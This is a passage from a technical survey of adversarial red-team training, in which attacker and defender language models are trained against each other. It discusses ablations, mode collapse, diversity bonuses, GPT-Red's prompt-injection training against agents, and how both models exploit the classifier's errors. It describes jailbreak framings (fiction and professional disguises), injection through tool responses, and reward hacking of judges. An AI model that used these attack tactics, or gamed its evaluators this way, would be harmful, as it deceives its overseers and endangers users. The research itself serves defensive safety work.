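| Prompt reward | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Advantage if added first | −0.30 | 0.90 | −1.51 | 0.90 |
| Advantage if normalised first | 1.23 | −0.08 | −1.08 | −0.08 |

Adding the rewards before normalising them trains the attacker to avoid the only prompt that worked. AdvGRPO normalises the combined advantages again across the batch, which changes their scale but keeps prompt 1's advantage higher than the other three.

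Bullwinkel and colleagues removed these components one at a time and trained each version with three random seeds for 300 steps. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across seeds. All columns are attack success rates except the last, which is compliance with XSTest's safe prompts.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2% | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 22.9 ± 5.8% | 1.9 ± 0.6% | 95.6 ± 1.8% |
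| Rewards added first | 5.9 ± 5.0% | 30.4 ± 14.9% | 27.3 ± 4.3% | 2.1 ± 1.4% | 96.8 ± 2.1% |
| Turns of one step | 6.0 ± 1.8% | 22.9 ± 6.6% | 28.2 ± 5.9% | 1.9 ± 0.5% | 96.3 ± 1.0% |
| No attacker training beforehand | 7.1 ± 1.5% | 32.1 ± 16.9% | 29.4 ± 6.0% | 3.1 ± 2.2% | 96.9 ± 1.0% |

Removing a component raised nearly every average failure rate, but three seeds are too few to establish the size of the effects. On WildJailbreak, the largest gap, 10.3 points when the attacker had no prior training, is about as large as its standard error. The more striking change was in the spread between seeds, which roughly tripled on WildJailbreak when the rewards were added first or the attacker started untrained. These two components may therefore matter mostly for making a single run reliable.

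Preparing the attacker before joint training probably matters because a group of responses with equal rewards provides no learning signal. When both models start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, and its rewards then hardly vary. Removing the attacker's tendency to refuse is a poor substitute for training it. A Llama model without refusals succeeded on 14% of AdvBench requests against GPT-4.1, compared with 73% for a trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen attacker. Normalising each kind of reward separately probably also helps through the attacker, since each of the defender's groups contains only one kind.

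None of the versions became unstable, and the defender stayed helpful in every run, so the ablations don't identify what went wrong in AdvGame's GRPO runs. Simultaneous updating is one possible cause that remains untested. AdvGame updates both models at the same time, while AdvGRPO and *MAGIC* always freeze one of them. Even the version with turns of one step alternates, so it doesn't test simultaneous updates. In the worked game, alternating updates follow a closed loop, while simultaneous updates spiral outward. AdvGRPO also trains adapters instead of whole models, and its developers choose the defender from the point where the attacker's reward levels off, before further training can fit the defender too closely to one opponent.

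AdvGRPO was stable but did not outperform AdvGame's DPO version. The original Qwen model failed on 85.9% of WildJailbreak prompts in one project's tests and 69.6% in the other's, so the table shows the share of those failures that training removed, which is a fairer comparison than raw failure rates.

| Test | AdvGame, DPO | AdvGame, GRPO | AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
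| HarmBench | 85% | 53% | 57% | 75% |
| WildJailbreak | 88% | 68% | 63% | 75% |
| DAN | 72% | 13% | 35% | 39% |
| WildGuardTest | 97% | 79% | 92% | 93% |

With attackers of equal size, AdvGRPO beats AdvGame's GRPO version on three tests but loses on WildJailbreak, whose plain requests AdvGame used as training seeds. AdvGame's DPO version does best on all four, although its defender answered only 81.2% of XSTest's safe prompts in AdvGame's tests, while AdvGRPO's defender answered 95.6% in AdvGRPO's own tests. GRPO can evidently train both models without breaking down, but it is still unclear whether it can match DPO's safety under the same judge, seeds and tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that their attackers' narrow range of prompts caused the weak results on DAN.

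### Models that collapse into nonsense

Even separate adapters on a frozen base model can break down. La Malfa and colleagues report that some of their adapters began to produce nonsense, typically an unbroken string of exclamation marks. The clearest case is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 defender with a rank-32 adapter, which worked normally halfway through training but was useless 50 steps later. The rank-16 version did not break down.

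| Adapter | Step | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Compliance, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 16 | 50 | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| Rank 16 | 100 | 75.6% | 88.4% |
| Rank 32 | 50 | 80.2% | 90.4% |
| Rank 32 | 100 | 100% | 3.2% |

The attack success rate of 100% here probably reflects a test that treats anything other than a refusal as a failure. Such a test counts a string of exclamation marks as a successful attack, even though it helps nobody do harm. Reading a sample of replies would distinguish this from a completely unsafe defender, the usual explanation for a 100% rate.

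A high adapter rank alone does not explain the collapse. The 3-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models did not collapse with rank-32 adapters, and AdvGRPO used rank 64 with no reported collapse. La Malfa and colleagues say that larger models need careful tuning to avoid collapse. Once a collapse is complete, the rewards can do little to reverse it. If every reply to a prompt is the same string, no reply scores better than another, and only the KL penalty still pulls the model back towards normal text.

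Fixes for other problems can also make a model produce nonsense. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the attacker a bonus for entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens, to keep its attacks varied. Entropy stayed moderate when the bonus had a maximum weight of 0.1. At 0.15, the bonus outweighed the reward for successful attacks, and the attacker's prompts became incoherent.

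## Attackers that settle on a few kinds of prompt

Mode collapse occurs when an attacker narrows to a few kinds of prompt. It is harder to notice than a collapse into nonsense because the prompts stay fluent and the attack success rate may even rise. The defender is then trained against only those kinds of prompt. An early case was the attacker of Perez and colleagues, which repeatedly used the word "invisible".

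### Why rewards narrow the attacker

Suppose the attacker has two disguises for the soup request, a scene in a novel and a message from a health inspector, and each gets the recipe half the time. An attacker that always uses the novel gets the same average reward as one that uses both. The reward doesn't favour variety, so chance determines which disguise the attacker keeps using.

To see how, let the attacker choose the novel with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and give each success an advantage of 1 and each failure −1. With a learning rate of $\eta$, one policy-gradient update changes $\theta$ by $\pm\eta(1-p)$ after a novel prompt and by $\pm\eta p$ after an inspector prompt. Ups and downs are equally likely, so the changes average zero. Their typical (root-mean-square) size is

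$$\eta\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

which is $0.5\eta$ at an even mixture but only $0.1\eta$ when the attacker uses the novel 99% of the time. A lucky run of successes therefore moves the attacker away from an even mixture quickly, while the way back is slow, because the attacker hardly ever tries the inspector and so seldom finds out that it works. If the inspector's share falls to 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight prompts contain it at all. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, describe a similar trap for an attacker that decides when to end a conversation: once it stops sampling one of its options, no change to the reward can bring that option back.

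If one disguise works slightly more often than the other, luck no longer matters, and training pushes steadily towards the better one.

A KL penalty is of limited help. When two prompts earn the same reward, the best penalised attacker uses them in the same proportion as its reference model. If the reference model would write the novel prompt 1,000 times as often as the inspector prompt, so will the trained attacker. Raising the penalty also makes attacks less successful, since a reference model is usually a poor attacker. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) tried several penalty weights in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, and none produced prompts that were both varied and effective.

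### Repeating one attack, or hopping between several

An attacker can rely on one kind of prompt for a whole run if the defender is frozen, but if the defender is also learning, that prompt stops earning reward. For example, once the defender learns to resist harmful requests framed as part of a novel, the attacker does better by posing as an inspector, and once the defender learns to resist that too, the attacker has to find another kind of prompt.

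OpenAI observed this pattern while training GPT-Red. The attacker's success rate dipped when the defender learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then moved on to another. Simple attempts to override the defender's instructions appeared early in training, followed later by more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's reasoning.

An attacker that switches disguises in this way can still use very few at any one time. If it uses ten disguises for 20 updates each, a sample from a single update contains only one kind of prompt, even though a sample from the whole run contains ten. The defender may then forget the earlier disguises while it trains on the latest, which would reward the attacker for returning to them.

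Measurements of variety therefore depend on when the prompts were written. Hong and colleagues pool prompts from all of training, so an attacker that moves from one tactic to another counts as varied. Liu and colleagues classify the tactics of attackers from steps 190 to 200 of a run, so an attacker that had used many tactics earlier might look collapsed.

### What the measures of variety miss

The most common measure, self-BLEU, compares wording. It takes short sequences of words from each prompt, usually two to five words long, and calculates how many also occur in the other prompts. A low score means little overlap. But consider these two requests to the restaurant's chatbot:

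- "Write a scene in which a cook teaches an apprentice the soup."
- "Draft a story where a chef explains the broth to a student."

They don't share a single pair of neighbouring words, so self-BLEU treats them as completely different, although the trick is the same.

Embedding distance compares prompts by meaning instead. A neural network turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and the distance depends on the angle between two such lists. The two requests are close by this measure, but it doesn't separate a prompt's subject from its tactic. A request for a novel about soup is far from a request for a novel about locksmiths, even though both use the same tactic, so an attacker with one tactic and many seeds can score well on diversity. Comparing several rewrites of the same seed mostly removes this problem.

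Researchers also look for clusters of similar attacks. Liu and colleagues reduced the embeddings of attacks on 1,000 different seeds to two dimensions, then used an algorithm that groups points in dense regions. A severe collapse is easy to see on the resulting map. However, the number of clusters depends on the settings of both the reduction and the grouping, and clusters can again reflect subjects rather than tactics.

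A more direct approach is to have a language model name the tactic behind each prompt and count the results. If a share $p_i$ of the prompts uses tactic $i$, the entropy is $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, and $2^H$ is the effective number of tactics. Four equally common tactics give 4, while one tactic at 97% and three at 1% each give about 1.2. This count can miss tactics not on the model's list, and it ignores combinations of tactics if each prompt gets only one label.

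### Paying the attacker for variety

Hong and colleagues added two kinds of bonus to the attacker's reward. In the notation used so far, their attacker maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R-\beta\log\frac{\pi_A(x\mid s)}{\pi_A^{\text{ref}}(x\mid s)}-\lambda\log\pi_A(x\mid s)+\sum_i\lambda_iB_i(x)\right].$$

The term with $\lambda$ is an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for spreading its probability over many prompts. Each $B_i$ is a novelty bonus, which rewards prompts that differ from everything the attacker has written so far in the run. One uses self-BLEU and the other uses embeddings.

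Without the novelty terms, the best attacker would be

$$\pi_A^*(x\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_A^{\text{ref}}(x\mid s)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta+\lambda}\right),$$

where $R(x)$ is the average reward of prompt $x$. The entropy bonus thus weakens the habits of the reference model. If that model favours the novel over the inspector by 1,000 to 1 and both work equally well, setting $\lambda=\beta$ reduces the ratio to about 32 to 1. But the bonus has no memory, so the attacker can go on earning it with the same mixture of prompts forever. A novelty bonus shrinks each time the attacker repeats itself, which forces it to move on.

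The experiments support this reasoning. The attacker was GPT-2, with only 137 million parameters, and in one task it added a few words to truncated film reviews so that another copy of GPT-2 would continue them offensively. The entropy bonus alone slightly improved embedding distance and left self-BLEU unchanged. The novelty bonuses increased variety much more, and all three bonuses together increased it the most. Sampling at a higher temperature also helped, but far less. Against two instruction-following models, the bonuses also raised the success rate, probably because successful prompts were harder to find there and exploration helped the attacker find them.

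The same small attacker found 196 prompts that led Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model to give replies that the classifier rated as toxic. Classifier errors may inflate this count. In one of the four published examples, the chatbot politely explains that a language model cannot become a doctor, and the classifier gives this reply a 94% probability of being toxic. The weights on the novelty bonus also need tuning, because a bonus that is too large rewards strange prompts more than successful ones.

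### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, found that attackers with such bonuses still tended either to collapse or to lose effectiveness. They changed the goal of training instead. Their attacker should write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward,

$$R(x)=\exp\!\big(\ell(x)/\tau_1\big)\;\pi_A^{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\tau_2},$$

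where $\ell(x)$ is the average log-probability that the classifier assigns to "toxic" over several replies. The constants $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ set how strongly toxicity and natural wording count.

This target is less novel than it looks. It has the same form as the best attacker under Hong and colleagues' objective without novelty bonuses, with $\tau_1=\beta+\lambda$ and $\tau_2=(\beta+\lambda)/\beta$. What changes is how training approaches it. The method comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a family of models that learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward, and it minimises

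$$\left(\log\frac{Z\,\pi_A(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2,$$

where $Z$ is a number that the system learns along with the attacker. The loss is zero for every prompt only if the probabilities are exactly proportional to the rewards. If two prompts have equal rewards but probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, no value of $Z$ makes both losses zero, so training lowers one probability and raises the other. The formula also remains valid for prompts that the current attacker did not write. Lee and colleagues therefore take about half of the training prompts from a store of earlier ones, which brings a rare attack back before the attacker forgets it.

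Choosing $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ is difficult. If toxicity counts for much more than naturalness, the attacker drifts towards odd prompts that happen to fool the classifier, but if naturalness counts for much more, it writes harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical prompts that the classifier scored as almost equally effective. The reference model scored one as much more natural, and by the published figures the attacker should write it more than $10^{24}$ times as often as either of the others.

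A second stage makes these choices matter less. Lee and colleagues collect the first-stage prompts that pass thresholds for both toxicity and natural wording, then train the original model to imitate them all equally, regardless of score. This second stage takes under 5% of the training time. They report that the resulting attacks were more varied and effective than those of earlier methods against five target models. They also report that a model trained to refuse these attacks also resisted attackers trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

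### Giving each attack its own goal

The systems above let the attacker choose what harm to aim for, so it can end up repeating one subject as well as one tactic. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, separated the choice of goal from the choice of tactic. A language model produces a long list of goals, either by continuing a few examples or by rewriting prompts from an existing dataset of human attacks. The goals only need to be varied, because the attacker is responsible for finding prompts that achieve them.

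Each goal comes with its own yes-or-no question, such as whether the reply urges the user to exercise daily. Another language model reads the reply, and its probability of answering "yes" is the success reward. When the goal is unsafe content, that probability makes up only half of the success reward, and a general moderation classifier supplies the other half. Because the question changes with the goal, an attacker can no longer succeed by pursuing the same goal every time. A further reward keeps the prompt close to an example written for the given goal.

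Beutel and colleagues found that this scored well on the usual measures of variety, but the attacker still relied on a few tactics. They therefore had it attack the same goal several times in a row, seeing its previous attempts each time. They rewarded it both for succeeding and for differing from those attempts. The measure of difference focused on style and tactics, so changing the subject did not help. They report that the attacks were considerably more varied than those from earlier methods and that success rates remained high.

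In most joint-training systems, the seed prompts and the faithfulness check already partly prevent the attacker from settling on a few kinds of prompt. A large seed collection keeps the subjects varied, but it doesn't stop the attacker from disguising every seed the same way.

### AdvGRPO and the thriller novel

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that as AdvGRPO training went on, the entropy of the attacker's token choices fell, and the attacker came to present almost every harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel.

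One of the two remedies they tried was an entropy bonus on the first five tokens of a prompt, where the attacker commits to a strategy. The bonus applied only while average entropy was below 2.0. Its weight rose when the attacker was doing badly and fell back when the attacker was winning. This was the bonus that made the prompts incoherent when its weight was too high.

The other remedy, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then rescales the updates so that the two effects cancel. It has no bonus that can grow out of control. In this setting it had little to correct, because the two effects were already nearly balanced.

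To compare the remedies, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attackers for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1. Each attacker then wrote eight prompts for every test request, and the researchers measured the embedding distances between prompts for the same request.

| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
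| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus improved both measures of variety but lowered success by about ten points. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the prompts and found that the gain in variety was superficial. A documentary maker, a screenwriter or a security trainer had replaced the novelist, but every prompt still placed the harmful request inside an invented or professional scenario.

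An entropy of 1.60 is equivalent to an even choice among about five tokens at each position, compared with fewer than three at 1.02. Prompts with this much variety in wording can still all use the same framing, such as a thriller. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a fix must reward new strategies, since GRPO reinforces whatever framing works and gives the attacker no incentive to try another. They suggest rewarding strategies that differ from those in earlier attacks or in the same group, and giving the attacker several different sets of instructions.

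The experiment does not show whether a defender that learns would have led the attacker to use more kinds of prompt, because the defender, GPT-4.1, stayed fixed. But Bullwinkel and colleagues believe that their attackers, which were trained jointly with defenders, also used only a few kinds.

### Training alone or with a learning defender

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of a learning defender more directly by comparing Self-RedTeam's attacker with one trained by the same algorithm against a fixed defender. The jointly trained attacker's prompts were 17.8% more varied, as measured by embedding distance. The attacker trained against the fixed defender began with scattered prompts but converged on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever seed it received. Its rewrites also became much less faithful to the seeds.

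GPT-4o then sorted about 250 prompts from each attacker into 35 published tactics.

| | Trained alone | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common tactic | 86.3% | 29.8% |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Effective number, benign seeds only | 3.3 | 4.9 |

The attacker trained alone nearly always wrapped the request in a detailed story or situation, as AdvGRPO's attackers did. Self-RedTeam's attacker used that tactic for 27.6% of its prompts, and most of the rest used softer wording, implied harm or moral justification. The difference between the two attackers is much smaller on benign seeds, so the attacker trained alone must have lost variety mainly on harmful ones.

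Liu and colleagues credit the learning defender for the variety, regardless of how else the attacker is trained. Their results only partly support this. The jointly trained attacker still used an effective 4.2 tactics without the extra supervised training, but without hidden reasoning it was the least varied of all by self-BLEU and embedding distance, below even the attacker trained alone. A learning defender was evidently not enough by itself to produce variety. An attacker that plans before it writes may switch tactics more easily when the defender blocks the current one.

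The Self-RedTeam paper also offers perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, as evidence of new attacks. The untrained model's perplexity was 24.7 on Self-RedTeam's prompts and 8.6 on a comparison set. The paper says in one place that the comparison prompts came from the attacker trained alone, and in another that they came from the untrained model. Perplexity cannot reveal mode collapse, because an attacker that repeats one very unusual prompt would score high.

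### Populations of opponents

A single learning defender gives the attacker only one set of weaknesses to exploit at a time. The alternative is to train a population of players, each against several opponents. A defender that sees both novelist and health-inspector prompts in every batch cannot forget how to handle one kind while it practises on the other. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) was an early application of this idea to language models, and used games of several rounds to develop a varied set of attackers. OpenAI counts this work among the closest precedents for GPT-Red, and describes GPT-Red as a dramatic increase in scale.

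Training against a population of defenders does not necessarily make the attacker's prompts varied. Suppose one defender falls only for the novel disguise and another only for the inspector, and the attacker meets each half the time. If the attacker cannot tell them apart, it wins half its games with either disguise or any mixture of the two, so it can still settle on one. If it can find out which defender it faces, it can win every game by choosing the right disguise, while an attacker that uses only one still wins half. Even then, an attack that beats every defender would remove the need for variety.

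Before GPT-Red's attacker commits to an attack, it can send trial versions to its current opponent, read what the defender did, and revise. It often also receives the defender's token probabilities and feedback from language-model judges. In a test with an untrained attacker, OpenAI found that revising one attack over several tries succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts, especially when the attacker had many tries.

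### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red mainly learns prompt injection, which means planting instructions that make a model act against the wishes of its user or developer. The instructions may sit in a chat message, or in a web page, email or file that the defender reads during a task. One training step runs as follows:

1. The system selects a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender to carry it out.
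2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the response from one of the defender's tools, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender delete files or reveal private data.
3. The attacker experiments on the defender and submits a final attack. The system discards the trial conversations.
4. Automatic checks test whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues the task from that point.
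6. The attacker earns reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns reward for resisting and finishing the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The validity checks take the place of the faithfulness check in other systems. They limit the attacker to what a real attacker could control, which is a single tool response or a few unimportant files. The attacker may not change the user's standing instructions, for example. Some checks also require the text to have the format of a real tool response or stay under a maximum length. OpenAI runs these checks with both ordinary programs and language models.

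When OpenAI used a single defender in its preliminary experiments, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Adding many defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weakness. OpenAI gives no figures for this narrowing, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The clearest published evidence comes from an early run against nine frozen defenders. OpenAI took the attacks that had succeeded against each defender and replayed them against the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had not settled on one attack that worked against all nine. It may still have relied on one tactic, since small adjustments for each defender could also stop an attack from working on the others. Because none of the defenders was learning, the test separates the effect of having several opponents from the effect of having opponents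 that adapt.

In separate experiments, later versions of a jointly trained attacker beat nearly every version of the defender, old or new, more often than earlier versions did. This suggests that the attacker was accumulating skills, not just switching between tricks. Attackers trained alone did better mainly against the defender they had trained on, did worse against unfamiliar ones, and were more prone to mode collapse, in line with the findings of Liu and colleagues.

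The final GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent commercial GPT-5 model. OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run. The training included some ordinary tasks to preserve abilities such as following instructions. It is less clear how much the defenders changed during this run, because OpenAI's summary refers to defenders trained at the same time as the attacker, while the description of the final run refers to a set of past models up to GPT-5.5.

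The trained attacker, GPT-Red, also adapted to systems it had not seen. OpenAI gave it a description and a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. After practising in the simulation, GPT-Red attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI read GPT-Red's attacks and reports that they vary widely even within one task, but it publishes none of the usual measures of variety.

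Most of this evidence concerns a problem other than harmful answers. In many of GPT-Red's chat tasks, an ordinary program can decide who won, for instance by checking whether the defender revealed a secret PIN. Checking whether it revealed the restaurant's soup recipe would be almost as easy, but deciding whether an answer helps someone do serious harm takes judgement.

GPT-Red includes refusal tasks, in which a written rubric measures how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it. Two extra filters reject prompts that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation or similar change, as well as prompts that do not resemble a plausible conversation. OpenAI states that GPT-Red has had less training on these tasks, so its success is stronger evidence about populations in prompt injection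 than about populations in a game scored by a harmfulness classifier.

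## How both models exploit errors in the classifier

Even an attacker with many tactics learns only what the classifier rewards. Neither model observes harm directly, so a wrong verdict trains both as strongly as a right one. Random errors do limited damage. If the classifier flagged 2% of safe replies regardless of their content, nearly every prompt would gain the same expected reward, and training would be noisier but would still push the models in the same direction. But real classifiers make systematic errors, and reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns reward by exploiting them, which researchers call reward hacking.

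### What each model gains from a mistake

Suppose the restaurant's classifier flags half of all replies that contain the word "recipe", even when the chatbot refuses to share the recipe. A prompt that draws the reply "I can't share that recipe" then earns the attacker a reward half the time. A disguised request that extracts the recipe may work one time in twenty, so the useless prompt earns ten times as much reward on average. Hong and colleagues' classifier made this kind of mistake when it rated a polite reply about becoming a doctor as almost certainly toxic.

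The attacker can also exploit the classifier by putting alarming words in the prompt. Many classifiers read the prompt along with the reply, so these words can raise the score of a harmless reply. Alternatively, the attacker can drop the seed's request and ask for something the defender readily provides but the classifier flags, such as a gory scene for a novel.

The defender benefits from the opposite errors. The classifier may label a harmful reply as safe if it opens with a warning, or count an evasive reply to a benign question as an answer. Under some scoring rules, even gibberish can count as an answer. In Self-RedTeam, if WildGuard labels a well-disguised harmful prompt as benign, the defender loses reward for refusing it and gains reward for answering. Only WildGuard's separate label for the reply then discourages a harmful answer.

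### False rewards multiply as real attacks become rare

Let $a$ be the share of attacks that truly succeed and $f$ the share of safe replies that the classifier wrongly flags. If it catches every real success, the share of the attacker's rewards that are false is

$$\frac{f(1-a)}{a+f(1-a)}.$$

With $a=1\%$ and $f=2\%$, 10,000 attacks produce 100 real successes and 198 false ones, so about two-thirds of the rewards are false. The same classifier does much less damage early in training, when the defender is weak:

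| Attacks that truly succeed | Real successes in 10,000 | False successes | False share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 140 | 4% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 15% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 95% |

As joint training succeeds, the game moves to the lower rows of this table. The attacker learns more and more from the classifier's mistakes, even though the classifier gets no worse. GRPO makes this worse because it gives a large advantage to a single flagged prompt in a group of failures, whether or not the flag is correct.

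Training does not remove the harmful replies that the classifier misses. Suppose that, on one disguised prompt, 70% of the untrained defender's replies are refusals, 28.5% are harmful replies that the classifier would catch, and 1.5% are harmful replies that it would miss. With a small KL penalty, training almost eliminates the replies that the classifier catches. Refusals and missed replies earn the same reward, so their ratio stays the same, and missed replies rise to 1.5/71.5, or 2.1%, of the total. The true failure rate falls from 30% to about 2.1%, but the rate measured with the classifier is close to zero, so further training has almost nothing to correct.

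The result is worse if the classifier mistakes the harmful replies it misses for helpful answers. If it scores them 0.2 above a refusal and the penalty weight is 0.1, the best defender multiplies the odds of these replies by $e^2$, or 7.4. They then make up about 14% of all replies, and the classifier still detects no harm.

### Evidence from changing the judge

The training judge's scores can be misleading. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* tested a version of AdvGame in which the judge rated replies one at a time instead of in pairs. Both models' reward curves looked better than in the main run, but by GPT-4o's grades the finished Qwen defender was much less safe. It failed on 30.8% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, compared with 8.5% in the main run.

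Paulus and colleagues conclude that single scores are easier to exploit. They also note that the two reward curves come from different judges, so the higher curve does not mean better play. A 7-billion-parameter judge gave higher rewards than the usual 32-billion-parameter one, which they read as a possible sign of exploitation. However, a judge that gives generous scores would produce the same curves without any exploitation, and noisier preferences could explain some of the loss of safety.

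A simple model shows why reading two replies together can help. A rating is $q+c+e$, where $q$ is the reply's quality, $c$ is how generous the judge happens to be on that reading, and $e$ is an error specific to the reply. If the judge reads both replies at once, $c$ is the same for both and cancels when the ratings are subtracted. Suppose one reply is better by 2 points, and $c$ and $e$ are normally distributed with standard deviations of 2 and 1. Separate readings then pick the better reply 74% of the time, and a joint reading picks it 92% of the time. But if a certain phrase always impresses the judge, that error is part of $e$ and does not cancel. Pairwise judging therefore offers less protection against the systematic errors that training exploits.

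Liu and colleagues instead changed the guard model, training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 version of Self-RedTeam with Qwen3Guard in place of WildGuard. They scored the results with WildGuard. Eight of the eleven measures improved, and the average relative gain was 4.0%. The eight that improved all concern harmful requests. Compliance with benign prompts fell slightly on both tests, from 97.9% to 97.6% on WildJailbreak and from 96.0% to 94.9% on XSTest, so part of the gain may come from extra caution.

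Liu and colleagues argue that if Self-RedTeam's improvements came from exploiting WildGuard, a defender trained with another guard model should do worse when scored by WildGuard. This argument makes errors specific to WildGuard an unlikely explanation, but the two guard models may share some errors. Liu and colleagues also cite benchmarks with predefined labels, such as XSTest. Those labels specify whether a prompt is harmful, but scoring the reply still requires a way to decide whether it is a refusal.

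The results in *MAGIC* allow a comparison between a guard model and a general-purpose judge. The table gives failure rates on HarmBench's 320 plain harmful requests.

| Qwen2.5 model | Defender | Guard model in training | Failures, Qwen3Guard | Failures, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Original | none | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| 7B | Self-RedTeam | WildGuard | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| 7B | MAGIC | Qwen3Guard | 1.9% | 13.4% |
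| 14B | Original | none | 9.4% | 17.8% |
| 14B | Self-RedTeam | WildGuard | 0.6% | 11.3% |
| 14B | MAGIC | Qwen3Guard | 0.6% | 6.3% |

MAGIC's 7B defender may have learned to exploit Qwen3Guard, but that alone cannot explain the gaps between the two judges. Self-RedTeam's defender shows a similar gap even though it never trained on Qwen3Guard's verdicts, and at 14B its gap is larger than MAGIC's.

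Guard models may share blind spots, so that training against WildGuard would also produce replies that Qwen3Guard misses. Another possible explanation is that the tests differ. In the Qwen3Guard evaluation, the judge receives only the first 512 tokens of each answer, so it would miss any harmful detail that comes later. *MAGIC*'s explanation is that GPT-4o judges more finely and more strictly. GPT-4o rated replies from 0 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The original 7B model's replies averaged 2.44, and those rated below 5 still averaged about 1.6. The attack success rate does not count these partly harmful replies.

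Researchers at Redwood Research had earlier found that a realism requirement does not necessarily prevent exploitation. They searched automatically for text that a language model rated as likely and that their injury classifier passed as harmless. When the language model was small and they had not tuned its threshold well, the search often returned seemingly random words that fooled both models. A KL penalty could have the same weakness, because it also relies on a language model's probabilities to keep the text realistic.

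### Checks on prompts and verdicts

A faithfulness check blocks the attacker's easiest shortcut, changing the request. AdvGame's instructions to the attacker define faithfulness differently for harmful and benign seeds. For a harmful seed, any answer to the rewritten prompt must also answer the seed, so the attacker may ask for more than the seed requires but not less. For a benign seed, any answer to the seed must also answer the rewritten prompt, so the attacker can't add a harmful request to a benign question and win when the defender refuses.

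AdvGame makes faithfulness a condition of winning, whereas *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus when a language model confirms that the rewritten prompt keeps the seed's meaning and aim. The strict requirement is safer, because an attacker can give up a bonus if changing the request earns more from the rest of the reward.

A strict faithfulness requirement can still fail if the check makes mistakes. Suppose faithful attacks succeed 1% of the time, the check wrongly passes 5% of prompts that change the request, and the classifier flags every reply to those prompts. If prompts that fail the check get no reward, changing the request earns five times the average reward of a faithful attack. AdvGame also uses a single language model for all its judging, with different instructions for each task, so a style of prompt that causes errors in the faithfulness check may cause errors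 in the other judgements too.

A faithful prompt can still contain the harmful material. For example, an attacker could write out the soup recipe and ask the defender to translate it. The prompt is about the right subject, and the classifier correctly finds a recipe in the reply, but the defender has revealed nothing that the attacker did not already have. GPT-Red has a filter for such prompts in its refusal tasks. The filter has to compare the prompt with the reply, because the reply alone does not show where the information came from.

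Using several judges reduces the errors they do not share. In the earlier example, suppose three judges each wrongly flag 2% of safe replies, independently, and the majority decides. The false-flag rate falls to 0.12%, and the false share of the attacker's rewards falls from two-thirds to about a tenth, provided the majority still catches every real success. If all three judges make half of their errors on the same replies, the false share is still about one half. Training would also push the attacker towards those shared errors, because they still produce rewards. Judges from different model families are therefore more useful than several copies of one model.

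A separate judge for the final evaluation can reveal exploitation but cannot prevent it. In AdvGame's test with single scores, GPT-4o's grades showed the problem, but the training judge's curves did not. Scoring a sample of exchanges with the second judge during training would reveal the problem sooner. If that judge influences the rewards, however, the models will start to exploit its errors too. It also cannot reveal errors that it shares with the training judge, so people still need to read some of the replies. When human raters checked MART, they found a much smaller improvement than its reward model's scores had indicated.

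### Training the judge as well

If a fixed classifier becomes less reliable as the attacker and defender learn its weaknesses, it can be trained further alongside them. Unlike a GAN's discriminator, however, a harmfulness classifier has no automatic source of correct labels, so some source outside the game has to define harm. If the three models learned only from one another, a classifier that labeled every reply safe would fully satisfy the defender's objective, and nothing in the game would correct the error.

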